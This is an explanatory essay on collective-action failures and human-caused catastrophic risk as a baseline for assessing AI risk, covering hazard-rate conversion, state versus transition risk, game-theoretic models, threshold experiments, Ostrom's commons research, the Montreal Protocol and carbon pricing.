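# Collective-action failures and human-caused catastrophic risk as a baseline for judging AI risk

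## What counts as a catastrophe, a baseline and a collective-action failure

Nuclear arsenals, a warming climate and weak defences against pandemics are human-made dangers. Each could do harm on a scale that hardly any government or company wants, and each persists largely because the people and institutions involved have reasons not to change. Artificial intelligence (AI) now appears on many lists of such dangers, and researchers and policymakers compare it with the older ones. What can we infer about the risk from AI from the serious risks humanity has already created?

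Some people find it reassuring to compare AI risk with older human-caused risks, because the world has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 and AI would be one more danger among several. The comparison can also be a warning, since the incentives behind the older dangers also act on the companies and states that build AI. It can even support building AI quickly, if capable AI might help against war and disease. People making these arguments often use the same few terms to mean different things.

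### Collective-action failure

Four housemates share a kitchen. Each would pay £6 to avoid cleaning it once, and each cleaning is worth £3 to every housemate, including the one who does it. One cleaning therefore yields £12 of benefit for £6 of effort, but the person who cleans gets only £3 of that benefit. If all four clean once a week, each ends the week £6 better off than if nobody cleans (four cleanings at £3, less £6 of effort).

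An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the person acting. Here it is the £9 that goes to the cleaner's housemates. The clean kitchen is a public good, something everyone benefits from whether or not they contributed. Free-riding is enjoying a public good without contributing to it. A housemate who free-rides by skipping a turn while the other three clean ends the week with £9 instead of £6. Skipping leaves a person £3 better off whatever the others do, so the house ends up with nobody cleaning.

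Economists call that state a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. Some equilibria are harmless, such as all drivers keeping to the left. The dirty kitchen is a collective-action failure because the housemates, each following their own incentives, produced an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together.

Protection against worldwide dangers has much the same structure. A country that funds disease surveillance pays the full cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit, while the rest goes to other countries and to people not yet born. But a danger can be human-caused without being a collective-action failure. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, mention the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to turn anthrax into a weapon. Its members intended to cause harm, so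 any collective-action failure would lie with everyone else, for investing too little in stopping them.

### Degrees and origins of catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm worldwide, but researchers disagree about how much harm qualifies. The most common threshold is the death of at least 10% of the world's population within months to years, or about 800 million people today, according to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026). The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, would not qualify. Other work uses much lower thresholds. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute cites an estimate of 1.6% a year for "severe" pandemics, defined as those that kill 0.1% of humanity, a level that COVID-19 probably passed. Applying that 1.6% to the 10% threshold would greatly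 overstate the danger.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which could happen even if many people survived. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), gave two examples of such a loss in an interview with Andy Fitch: a ruined environment in which people can never again be more than foragers, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can overthrow. A war that ended industrial civilisation would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors' descendants could never rebuild. Nobody knows whether recovery or permanent collapse is more likely. Baum reports that Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expect survivors to recover in most cases, though Baum and colleagues were less hopeful in earlier work.

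Whether a risk counts as natural or human-caused depends on the origin of the hazard. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are natural hazards, whereas people make warheads and emit greenhouse gases. But the harm also depends on who is exposed to the hazard and how vulnerable they are, and human activity shapes both. For example, a virus that jumps from a wild animal to a hunter is natural in origin, but air travel can carry it to other continents.

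### From a yearly rate to a probability over a century

Some authors state risks per year and others per century, so a comparison has to begin with a conversion. The hazard rate, written λ, is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays constant, the chance of escaping the event shrinks by the same proportion every year, and after *t* years it stands at exp(−λt). The chance that the event has happened by then is the remainder:

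P = 1 − exp(−λt)

For a rate of 0.1% a year over a century, λ is 0.001 and *t* is 100, so λt is 0.1 and P is 1 − 0.905, or about 9.5%. Multiplying 0.1% by 100 gives 10%, which is close enough for most purposes, but this shortcut fails for larger rates. At 1% a year, it gives 100% over a century, while the formula gives 63%.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the rate from the probability, as λ = −ln(1 − P)/t. Ord's judgement that an existential catastrophe has about a one in six chance of happening in the coming century corresponds to an average of 0.18% a year. If the rate varies over the period, λ is its average, so a century with a steady rate of 0.18% a year can have the same total risk as one with almost all its danger in a single decade.

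### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described this difference in timing as one between state risk and transition risk, and Ord adopted the distinction in *The Precipice*. State risk accumulates while the world remains vulnerable. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* repeats the usual example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone can deflect it. Transition risk, or step risk, is a risk that humanity takes once, when it moves from one condition to another. A longer transition is not in itself more dangerous than a shorter one.

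A hazard rate describes a state risk well but a transition risk poorly, because the danger of a transition depends on an event happening rather than on how much time passes. The risk per century from a transition is the probability that it happens within the century multiplied by the probability that it ends in catastrophe if it does. Two people who agree that AI carries a 10% risk this century would want different policies if one thinks powerful AI is nearly certain to arrive and fairly safe, and the other thinks it is unlikely to arrive and very dangerous.

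AI is the standard example of a transition risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes a risk that spikes when someone first creates a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. Cumulative risk then stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or a superintelligence that shares human goals is powerful enough to remove every further danger. That is a strong assumption. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list three routes from AI to global catastrophe, and only the loss of control over a superhuman system resembles a single step. The other two, AI in warfare and AI that speeds up dangerous science, look more like state risks. They would continue every year while many people had such systems and no single system policed the rest.

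Natural risks also correspond only loosely to state risks, and human-caused risks to transition risks. The EA Forum entry notes that the two distinctions tend to coincide, and infers that most existential risk comes from moving into new conditions, since human-caused dangers make up most of the total. But nuclear war is human-caused, and McAleese classes it as a state risk because its cumulative probability grows with every year the arsenals exist.

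### What long survival rules out, and what it cannot

There is real evidence about the rate of natural extinction, because humanity has faced asteroids and volcanoes for as long as it has existed. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies the formula for surviving *t* years to the past. Fossils show that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of natural extinction were as high as 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. If the rate were close to zero, survival would be close to certain. Humanity's survival is therefore very strong evidence against the higher rate, but only moderate evidence against a rate of 1 in 87,000, which would have given humanity a one in ten chance of surviving.

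These ratios measure how well a given rate accounts for the record. They don't give the probability that the rate is that high, which would also depend on one's prior beliefs. The first two rows below come from the 2019 paper, with its yearly figures also converted to per-century figures. The third row applies the same formula to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapon.

| Record of survival | Rate at which survival had a 1 in 10 chance | Rate at which survival had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
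|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 a year; 0.1% a century | 1 in 14,000 a year; 0.7% a century |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 a year; 0.01% a century | 1 in 140,000 a year; 0.07% a century |
| 81 years (since 1945) | 2.8% a year; 94% a century | 17% a year; near certainty over a century |

The sample may be biased, because only a species that has survived can estimate its own extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this bias. Their main argument is that a high extinction rate would make a long record like ours unlikely. If species like ours typically lasted 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have had to do so unusually fast, and would look back on a record of about 1,000 years, not 200,000. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to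 emerge.

The reply fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to appear, because every observer would then see a long record of survival whatever the risk. The 2019 paper calls such a fixed schedule implausible, citing art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe. The bounds also fit evidence less prone to the same bias, such as the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other human species, which have a median of about 620,000 years in the fossil record. The argument holds up well for extinction from purely natural causes.

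The bound assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen, and it concerns only extinction. Baum criticises both points. A solar storm like that of 1859, which disrupted the telegraph, would have harmed almost nobody for most of human history, but today it could damage satellites and power grids across continents. Civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old, and the present global one is far younger, so the survival of foragers over 200,000 years is weak evidence about whether supply chains would survive a supereruption. The bound is therefore no use for estimating the risk of natural *global* catastrophe, whether the threshold is the loss of 10% of humanity or the collapse of civilisation.

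Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that modern conditions can worsen a natural hazard, and they use the bound to show how large that effect would have to be. Anyone who claims that natural disease now carries more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year must hold that human activity has multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tighter bound. Human activity would then account for nearly all of that risk.

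The method has very little data for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI. As the last row of the table shows, 81 years without extinction are not strong evidence against a rate that would make extinction this century more likely than not. Baum gets a similar contrast from a rule of thumb for events that have never happened, which estimates the yearly probability as one divided by three times the number of years without the event. With 200,000 years this gives about 2 in a million, and with the 77 years between 1945 and his paper it gives about 0.4%. The second figure is large because the record is short, so it does not measure nuclear risk. The rule would give an even higher figure for a newer technology.

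The case that human-caused risk exceeds natural risk must therefore come from elsewhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rough calculation from President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year alone was more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and they say that this part of their argument is far more speculative. Their conclusion is probably right, but it rests on judgement about particular dangers. The fossil record only provides a low estimate of natural risk to compare those dangers with.

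### Three meanings of "baseline"

Baseline risk is the risk that someone compares AI risk to. People use the phrase with at least three meanings, and many disputes arise because they switch between them.

One meaning of "baseline", used for ranking risks, is the sum of all risks from sources other than AI in the world as it is actually developing. Ord's figures give a baseline of this kind. His estimate of one in six for the century includes one in ten from AI, and engineered pandemics and all other sources make up the rest. Calculating the sum requires deciding how to handle overlaps. If a group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, the resulting deaths could be counted under either AI or pandemics, but including them under both would count them twice.

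A different baseline is the risk in a world where nobody ever builds powerful AI. AI would also change other risks, so removing it from a ranking of risks does not give this baseline. AI might lower the other risks by helping with vaccines or early warning, and might raise them by speeding up weapons research or a military crisis. This is the baseline that matters to someone deciding whether to build powerful AI, or how long to wait. It is also the hardest to estimate, because nobody will observe that world if powerful AI is built.

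"Baseline" can also mean what people can already do without a given AI system, using search engines, textbooks, colleagues and older software. The system's marginal risk is the increase over that level. This comparison concerns one product and one kind of misuse, and testers can partly measure the increase by giving some people the system and others only the existing tools.

The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that dangers other than AI carry a 6% chance of existential catastrophe over the century, and AI itself carries 5%. Suppose also that the other dangers would carry 8% if nobody built AI, because AI would not be there to help reduce them. AI is then a smaller risk than the others combined, but building it raises the total risk from 8% to about 11%. If the danger lies in later systems, a tester who compares a current chatbot with a search engine might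 find no difference. A headline could report any of these results as AI risk "compared with the baseline", even though they answer different questions.

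## How sensible individual choices can produce a shared disaster

The shared kitchen stayed dirty because cleaning it took more effort than each housemate's own share of the benefit was worth. Larger groups can fail for the same reason. They can also fail because members don't trust one another, because each waits for someone else to act, or because one member acts alone on a mistaken judgement. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another, so it helps to know which one is causing a given danger.

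### A public good with ten players

Ten players each start with 10 units of money and decide how much of it to put into a common pool. Every unit in the pool pays 0.3 to each player, including the one who gave it, so a unit costs its giver 1 and is worth 3 to the group. If a player gives *g* and the whole group gives *G*, that player ends with

payoff = 10 − *g* + 0.3*G*

Because *G* includes *g*, giving one more unit changes the giver's payoff by −1 + 0.3, a loss of 0.7. The loss is the same however much the others give, so a player who cares only about money always does best by giving nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, nobody gives anything and everyone keeps 10. If all ten gave everything, each would end with 30. But if one player gave nothing while the other nine gave everything, the free-rider would end with 37 and the others with 27.

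The same problem arises whenever a contribution costs more than it returns to the contributor but less than it returns to the group. If a contribution costs *c* and returns *b* to each of *N* players, the condition is *bN* > *c* > *b*. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) uses this condition to model countries deciding whether to cut emissions.

Real players start out more generous than the theory predicts, but *Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that free-riding took over after several rounds in many experiments. Cooperation became stable when the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to punish those who had free-ridden in the previous round. Punishment was expensive, though. The net gain was low and appeared only after many rounds.

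Repeating the game can also encourage cooperation, even without fines. Suppose all ten players give everything until somebody stops, after which nobody gives again. A player who cheats ends that round with 37 instead of 30, but then gets 10 instead of 30 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *q*, a player can expect *q*/(1 − *q*) more rounds, and cheating leaves the player worse off on average once *q* is above about 26%. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) calls the influence of future rounds on present choices the shadow of the future, and treats it as one of the main reasons states sometimes cooperate with no authority above them.

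The threat has to be believable, however. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists what the theory of repeated games requires: patient players, a game without a fixed end, and actions that everyone can observe. Catastrophes fit these requirements poorly because the disaster may end the game before anyone can retaliate.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

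The ten-player game is a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing, whatever the other does, but both would get lighter sentences if both kept quiet than if both informed. Cooperation is also valuable but not automatic in two other games. In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions, and any hunter can leave to chase a rabbit. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but they crash if neither swerves.

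A player "defects" by refusing the cooperative choice, that is, by informing, chasing the rabbit or driving straight on. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one player from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), using Oye's orderings.

| Game | Both cooperate | I defect, the other cooperates | I cooperate, the other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
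| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Trust doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. A suspect who is certain the other will keep quiet still does better by informing, because the payoff is 4 instead of 3. Somebody has to change the payoffs, usually by enforcing a penalty for defection that is larger than the gain.

A hunter has no such temptation, since a share of the stag is better than a rabbit. The danger is that someone else might leave. If we treat the ranks as amounts of money, staying is worthwhile when the chance that all the others will stay is at least 50%. One partner can easily meet that threshold, but nine partners who decide independently would each have to be about 93% reliable. A stag hunt therefore calls for assurance, such as inspections or public commitments that let each member see that the others are still taking part.

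Chicken has two equilibria. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver wants to be the one who goes straight. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. This kind of commitment is powerful, but it is dangerous because both drivers may try it. It is safer for both to commit, before they set off, to a rule about who gives way.

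Oye argues that cooperation is less likely in a prisoner's dilemma than in the other two games. He also warns against assuming that every conflict fits one of these games. If the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to arms control, they were in what game theorists call deadlock, and no agreement could have made both better off. Such a race may be terrible for the rest of the world, but it isn't a collective-action failure for the two countries. To show that an arms race is a collective-action failure, we need evidence that both sides would have preferred mutual restraint.

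One way to escape the prisoner's dilemma is to penalize cheating. If the penalty pushes the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner below the payoff from mutual cooperation, the 4 and the 3 in the top row swap places and the game becomes a stag hunt. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes this change and another that removes the conflict of interest completely.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

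In the ten-player game every unit counts equally, whoever gives it. Greenhouse gas emissions work roughly like that, since a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many public goods work differently. Some depend only on the smallest contribution and others only on the largest, rather than on the sum of everyone's contributions.

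A dyke around a low island is a weakest-link good, because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Suppose each player in the ten-player game gets 3 for every unit of the *smallest* contribution. If everyone else gives 10, a player who gives 9 saves 1 and loses 3, so free-riding doesn't pay. But if one player gives only 2, anything the others give above 2 is wasted. Any level of giving from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium if everyone gives the same amount, so the players face a stag hunt. Rich players also have a selfish reason to help poor ones. If one player can't afford to contribute, any other player gains by paying the missing unit, which costs 1 and returns 3.

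Deflecting an asteroid is closer to a best-shot good, since one successful mission protects everybody and a second adds nothing. Suppose each of the ten players gets 1.5 for every unit of the *largest* contribution. Any player would then gain by paying for the whole effort alone, but each would rather someone else did it, which makes this a ten-player game of chicken. If the return were only 0.3 per unit, as in the original game, nobody would pay, although the group would gain 3 for each unit spent.

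Free-riding should therefore be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who moved in turn, and their results strongly supported it. A single danger can involve more than one kind of good. For example, keeping a dangerous virus from escaping depends on the least careful laboratory, but inventing a vaccine may depend on the best one.

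### The unilateralist's curse

A weakest-link good can fail because one member does too little, but one member can also cause harm by doing something that everyone else has rightly decided against. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the result affects all twenty.

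Nobody in the story is selfish. Each country wants what is best for the world and makes an honest estimate of the project's value, with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Let *V* be the true value and *F*(*x*) the probability that an error is at most *x*. A single actor wrongly believes that a harmful project is worthwhile with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the probability that at least one of *N* actors does so is

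*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the errors in the actors' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1, which makes it moderately harmful. One actor goes ahead with probability 16%. The chance that at least one does is about half with four actors, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. Even if a large group's average judgement is excellent, its most optimistic member decides whether the project goes ahead.

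Strictly speaking, this isn't a collective-action failure, because nobody's incentives conflict with the group's interest, so punishing selfishness would not prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone able to act alone should become more reluctant to do so, until the group as a whole acts about as often as it should. In one version of their model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, an actor with one counterpart should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at more than 0.54. With three counterparts, the threshold rises to 1. Actors can also share their evidence or defer to a joint decision, although sharing evidence doesn't help when publishing it would be the harmful act.

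Real cases are harder to judge. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb. He kept quiet until war broke out, then told colleagues because he feared a German bomb. His disclosure set off the British bomb project, and Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too early to tell whether disclosing the idea was a mistake.

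Caution can also do harm, because the same mathematics applies in reverse when any member of a group can block a good project, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people who act without permission often do good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves do not claim that history clearly supports their principle. The model also assumes that errors are independent. If all twenty countries rely on the same climate models, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and adding more countries will raise the danger by less than the formula suggests. The curse is most worrying for actions that are irreversible, open to many actors and more likely to be harmful than helpful.

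### Experiments on avoiding a shared loss

In a standard public-goods game, the group gains less when players give too little. A catastrophe may involve a threshold beyond which everyone suffers a large loss. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) modelled such a loss in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Students played in groups of six. Each started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

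Half of the groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, and the others only just missed it. Groups facing the lower risks generally failed, but we shouldn't count all of those failures as mistakes. Players who shared the burden equally would each pay €20 and keep €20. Players who paid nothing could expect to keep €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at the 50% risk and €36 at the 10% risk. Missing the target was therefore worse for everyone only at the 90% risk.

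The students in that experiment knew how much they had to save. Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know the threshold. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips for €0.10 each and another ten for €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the simplest version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Players first announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, but neither was binding.

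With a known threshold, the natural agreement is for each player to buy 15 chips, at a cost of €6. Nobody gains by breaking it, because doing so saves at most €6 and loses €15. Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player can't reach 150 alone. The game is a stag hunt, so players who can talk to one another should manage to coordinate. Barrett makes the same argument about treaties in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If the benefit of avoiding a known threshold is large enough, the fear of crossing it can hold an agreement together without any other penalty.

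Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with equal probability. Each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. An expensive chip costs €1. With the usual €0.05 return, it is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group, so the players are again in a prisoner's dilemma. The group would do best to buy 200 chips and remove the danger, but a player who thinks only of money should buy none.

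| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200) | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but when the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at best a 20% chance. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, but bought about half as many chips. Most of them bought fewer than they had pledged, whereas 98% of the players who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged. The theory was partly wrong,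 since it predicted that players facing an uncertain threshold would buy no chips, and more than a third of them bought exactly ten, the number available at the low price.

Even a large improvement in scientists' estimates of the threshold might not change behaviour unless the estimates become very precise. If the threshold lies within a range of *w* chips, an extra chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which covers the €1 price only if *w* is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg looked for a dividing line of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With ranges of 20 chips or more, every group failed to avoid the loss. With a range of 10, 40% of the groups avoided it, compared with 80% when the threshold was certain.

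Real groups might also receive better information only after they have started to fail. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game with six players per group. The threshold was $120 for some groups and anywhere between $0 and $240 for others, and some of the uncertain groups learned a narrower range halfway through. When the threshold was certain, 90% of groups saved at least $120, compared with 30% when it stayed fully uncertain. Narrowing the range to $84–$156 raised the share only to 40%, while narrowing it to $108–$132 raised it to 70%.

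With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, although the groups with the precise warning did save significantly more money. Even so, only 20% of them reached the $132 that would have made them safe. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold, so a vague danger can still encourage cooperation, even if not enough.

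### What students in a laboratory can show about states

These experiments isolate a cause well because the groups played under nearly identical rules and could exchange the same kinds of messages. A change in what they knew about the threshold reduced the success rate from 80% to zero. Hostility and ignorance of the rules can't explain that drop, so the results support the claim that incentives alone can produce a shared loss, even among people who can talk and who agree about what would be best.

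The laboratory results don't show how often states will fail. A government facing mass death has far more at stake than a student who could lose €15, which might make it more careful. States can also inspect one another, write penalties into a treaty and return to the negotiations for decades, none of which the students could do. But the students bore the losses from their own choices, whereas a minister may leave office long before the damage arrives. These differences could make states either more or less likely to fail than the students, so the laboratory figures are not a reliable upper or lower limit.

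Inequality is another complication. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which the rules forced three players to pay the maximum for three rounds while three others paid nothing. Once everyone was free to choose, the players who had kept their money continued to give much less. Letting players make pledges greatly improved the group's chances of success, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference. A game between ten equal players leaves out the problem of who ought to pay.

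The laboratory thresholds also came from a spinning wheel or a computer, with odds that everyone knew, but nobody can state such odds for a real catastrophe. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews earlier experiments in which groups didn't know the odds. Some found that these groups did worse, and others found no significant difference.

### Why some commons fail and others last

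Long before these experiments, two American writers had made influential arguments that groups would usually fail. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to provide too little of what their members want in common, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. If a contribution costs $1 and is worth $3 to the group, each member of a group of two gets $1.50 back and will pay. In a group of a thousand, each gets back only $0.003. Olson allowed for exceptions. A member who receives 40% of the benefit gets back $1.20 and will pay even if nobody else does, and a large group can sometimes offer its members private rewards for contributing.

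*The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, describes a pasture open to all, where each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. If an extra cow earns its owner 1 and costs each of ten herders 0.3, the owner is 0.7 better off and the group is 2 worse off. This is the ten-player game with the signs reversed, because the herders take too much instead of giving too little. Every herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin concluded that people would have to give up free access, either by dividing the commons into private property or by accepting rules backed by coercion.

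The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied with cases where this hadn't happened. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and pastures that their users had managed for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, had long used a rule that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule limited the herd, and any neighbour could check whether someone was breaking it.

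Ostrom found that communities succeed more often under some conditions, which Dasdan summarises as small groups, clear boundaries, the capacity to monitor and graduated sanctions. Dasdan notes that many commons lack them. Clear boundaries let users know who is entitled to the resource and keep outsiders from taking what the users save. Monitoring makes cheating risky. Graduated sanctions begin with a mild penalty, so one bad season or honest mistake doesn't destroy the arrangement. Ostrom also stressed that rules work better when the people who must follow them can help change them.

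Ostrom's evidence disproves the idea that a commons must end in ruin unless someone privatises it or the state takes over. It is less encouraging about worldwide dangers. No country can fence off its share of the atmosphere, and billions of people are affected. Many of the communities she studied also improved their rules through trial and error, which works only if the errors are survivable. But there are fewer than 200 states, and for some dangers only a handful of them matter, so the group that has to cooperate can be much smaller than the group at risk.

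Governments, markets and communities can also be combined. De Neufville (2021) concludes that each can solve some collective-action problems but none can solve them all. His article, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes a review he wrote with Seth Baum.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed the game

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Every country benefits from an intact ozone layer, so each had a reason to let the others give up CFCs first. Governments nevertheless agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

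The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that a country will want to join if it loses more from such restrictions than it gains from free-riding, provided that enough others join. In the ten-player game, suppose that each country that gives its 10 units also restricts trade with every country that doesn't, and that an outsider loses 1 for each country that restricts trade with it. (This ignores what the restrictions cost the countries that impose them.) An outsider facing nine members now ends with 28 instead of 37, so it does better to join and end with 30. But a country that joins alone ends with 3, compared with 10 if it stays out. The game now has two equilibria, with everybody in or everybody out, which makes it a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

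In a stag hunt, each player needs assurance that the others will cooperate, and the protocol provided some. It would take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. A government could therefore sign without fear of bearing the costs almost alone.

Poorer countries had less money to replace their equipment, and many had more urgent problems than the ozone layer. The treaty gave them extra time, and in 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund through which richer countries would pay for much of the switch. In the ten-player game, each unit a player gives leaves that player 0.7 worse off and the other nine 2.7 better off in total, so the nine can compensate the giver and still gain. But the payers can also free-ride by leaving one another to pay, so a fund needs agreed contributions.

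Chemical companies also developed substitutes, which made it cheaper to give up CFCs. If the cost of a contribution in the game falls from 1 to 0.5, the giver's loss shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2, and a much milder trade penalty is enough. If the cost falls below 0.3, the giver gains from contributing and no treaty is necessary.

Other treaties have changed the incentives without trade penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, which limited oil pollution from tankers through technical standards. Such standards can become more attractive to each country as more countries adopt them.

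The ozone case was favourable because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, the products that contained them crossed borders openly, and the industry could survive without them. Barrett and Dannenberg call climate change more complex, though they expect similar strategies to work better than fear of the danger alone. A trade penalty works only if the excluded country would miss the trade and the other countries would rather give up that trade than let the excluded country free-ride.

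## Climate change and air pollution

The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed outside it. Barrett pointed out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) that the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty negotiated ten years later, had no such penalties. A country could ignore Kyoto without losing any trade, and it had little to gain from cutting its own emissions.

### Who pays for a tonne avoided

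When a power company burns less coal, the company and its customers pay for the change, but nearly all the climate benefit goes to people in other countries. Economists call the worldwide harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide the social cost of carbon. Suppose it is $100 and each country's share of the harm equals its share of world economic output. A country with 1% of world output saves itself $1 of harm for each tonne it cuts, and a country with a quarter saves itself $25. If their governments cared only about their own citizens, the first would make no cuts costing more than $1 a tonne and the second none costing more than $25, although the world gains from every cut that costs less than $100.

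In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus extended this reasoning to the whole world. A country acting alone sets a carbon price of θγ, where θ is its share of world output and γ is the social cost of carbon. Weighting each country's price by its size gives a world average of γ multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. For ten equal countries, that sum is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. For real economies it is about 12%, so countries acting separately would price carbon at about 12% of the level that would be best for them together.

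The effect on temperature is just as small. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A country that produces 1% of those emissions would lower the peak by about 0.001°C if it stopped emitting for five years. Much of that benefit would go to people who are now children or not yet born, who cannot pay for the cuts or punish anyone for failing to make them.

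### Why deep treaties have few members

No authority can force a country to join a climate treaty or stay in it, so the treaty must be self-enforcing. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and again in his 1998 paper, Barrett asked how much such a treaty can achieve. Members can threaten to stop cutting emissions if one of them leaves. But the threat is credible only if the remaining members would be better off stopping their cuts than continuing them without the country that left.

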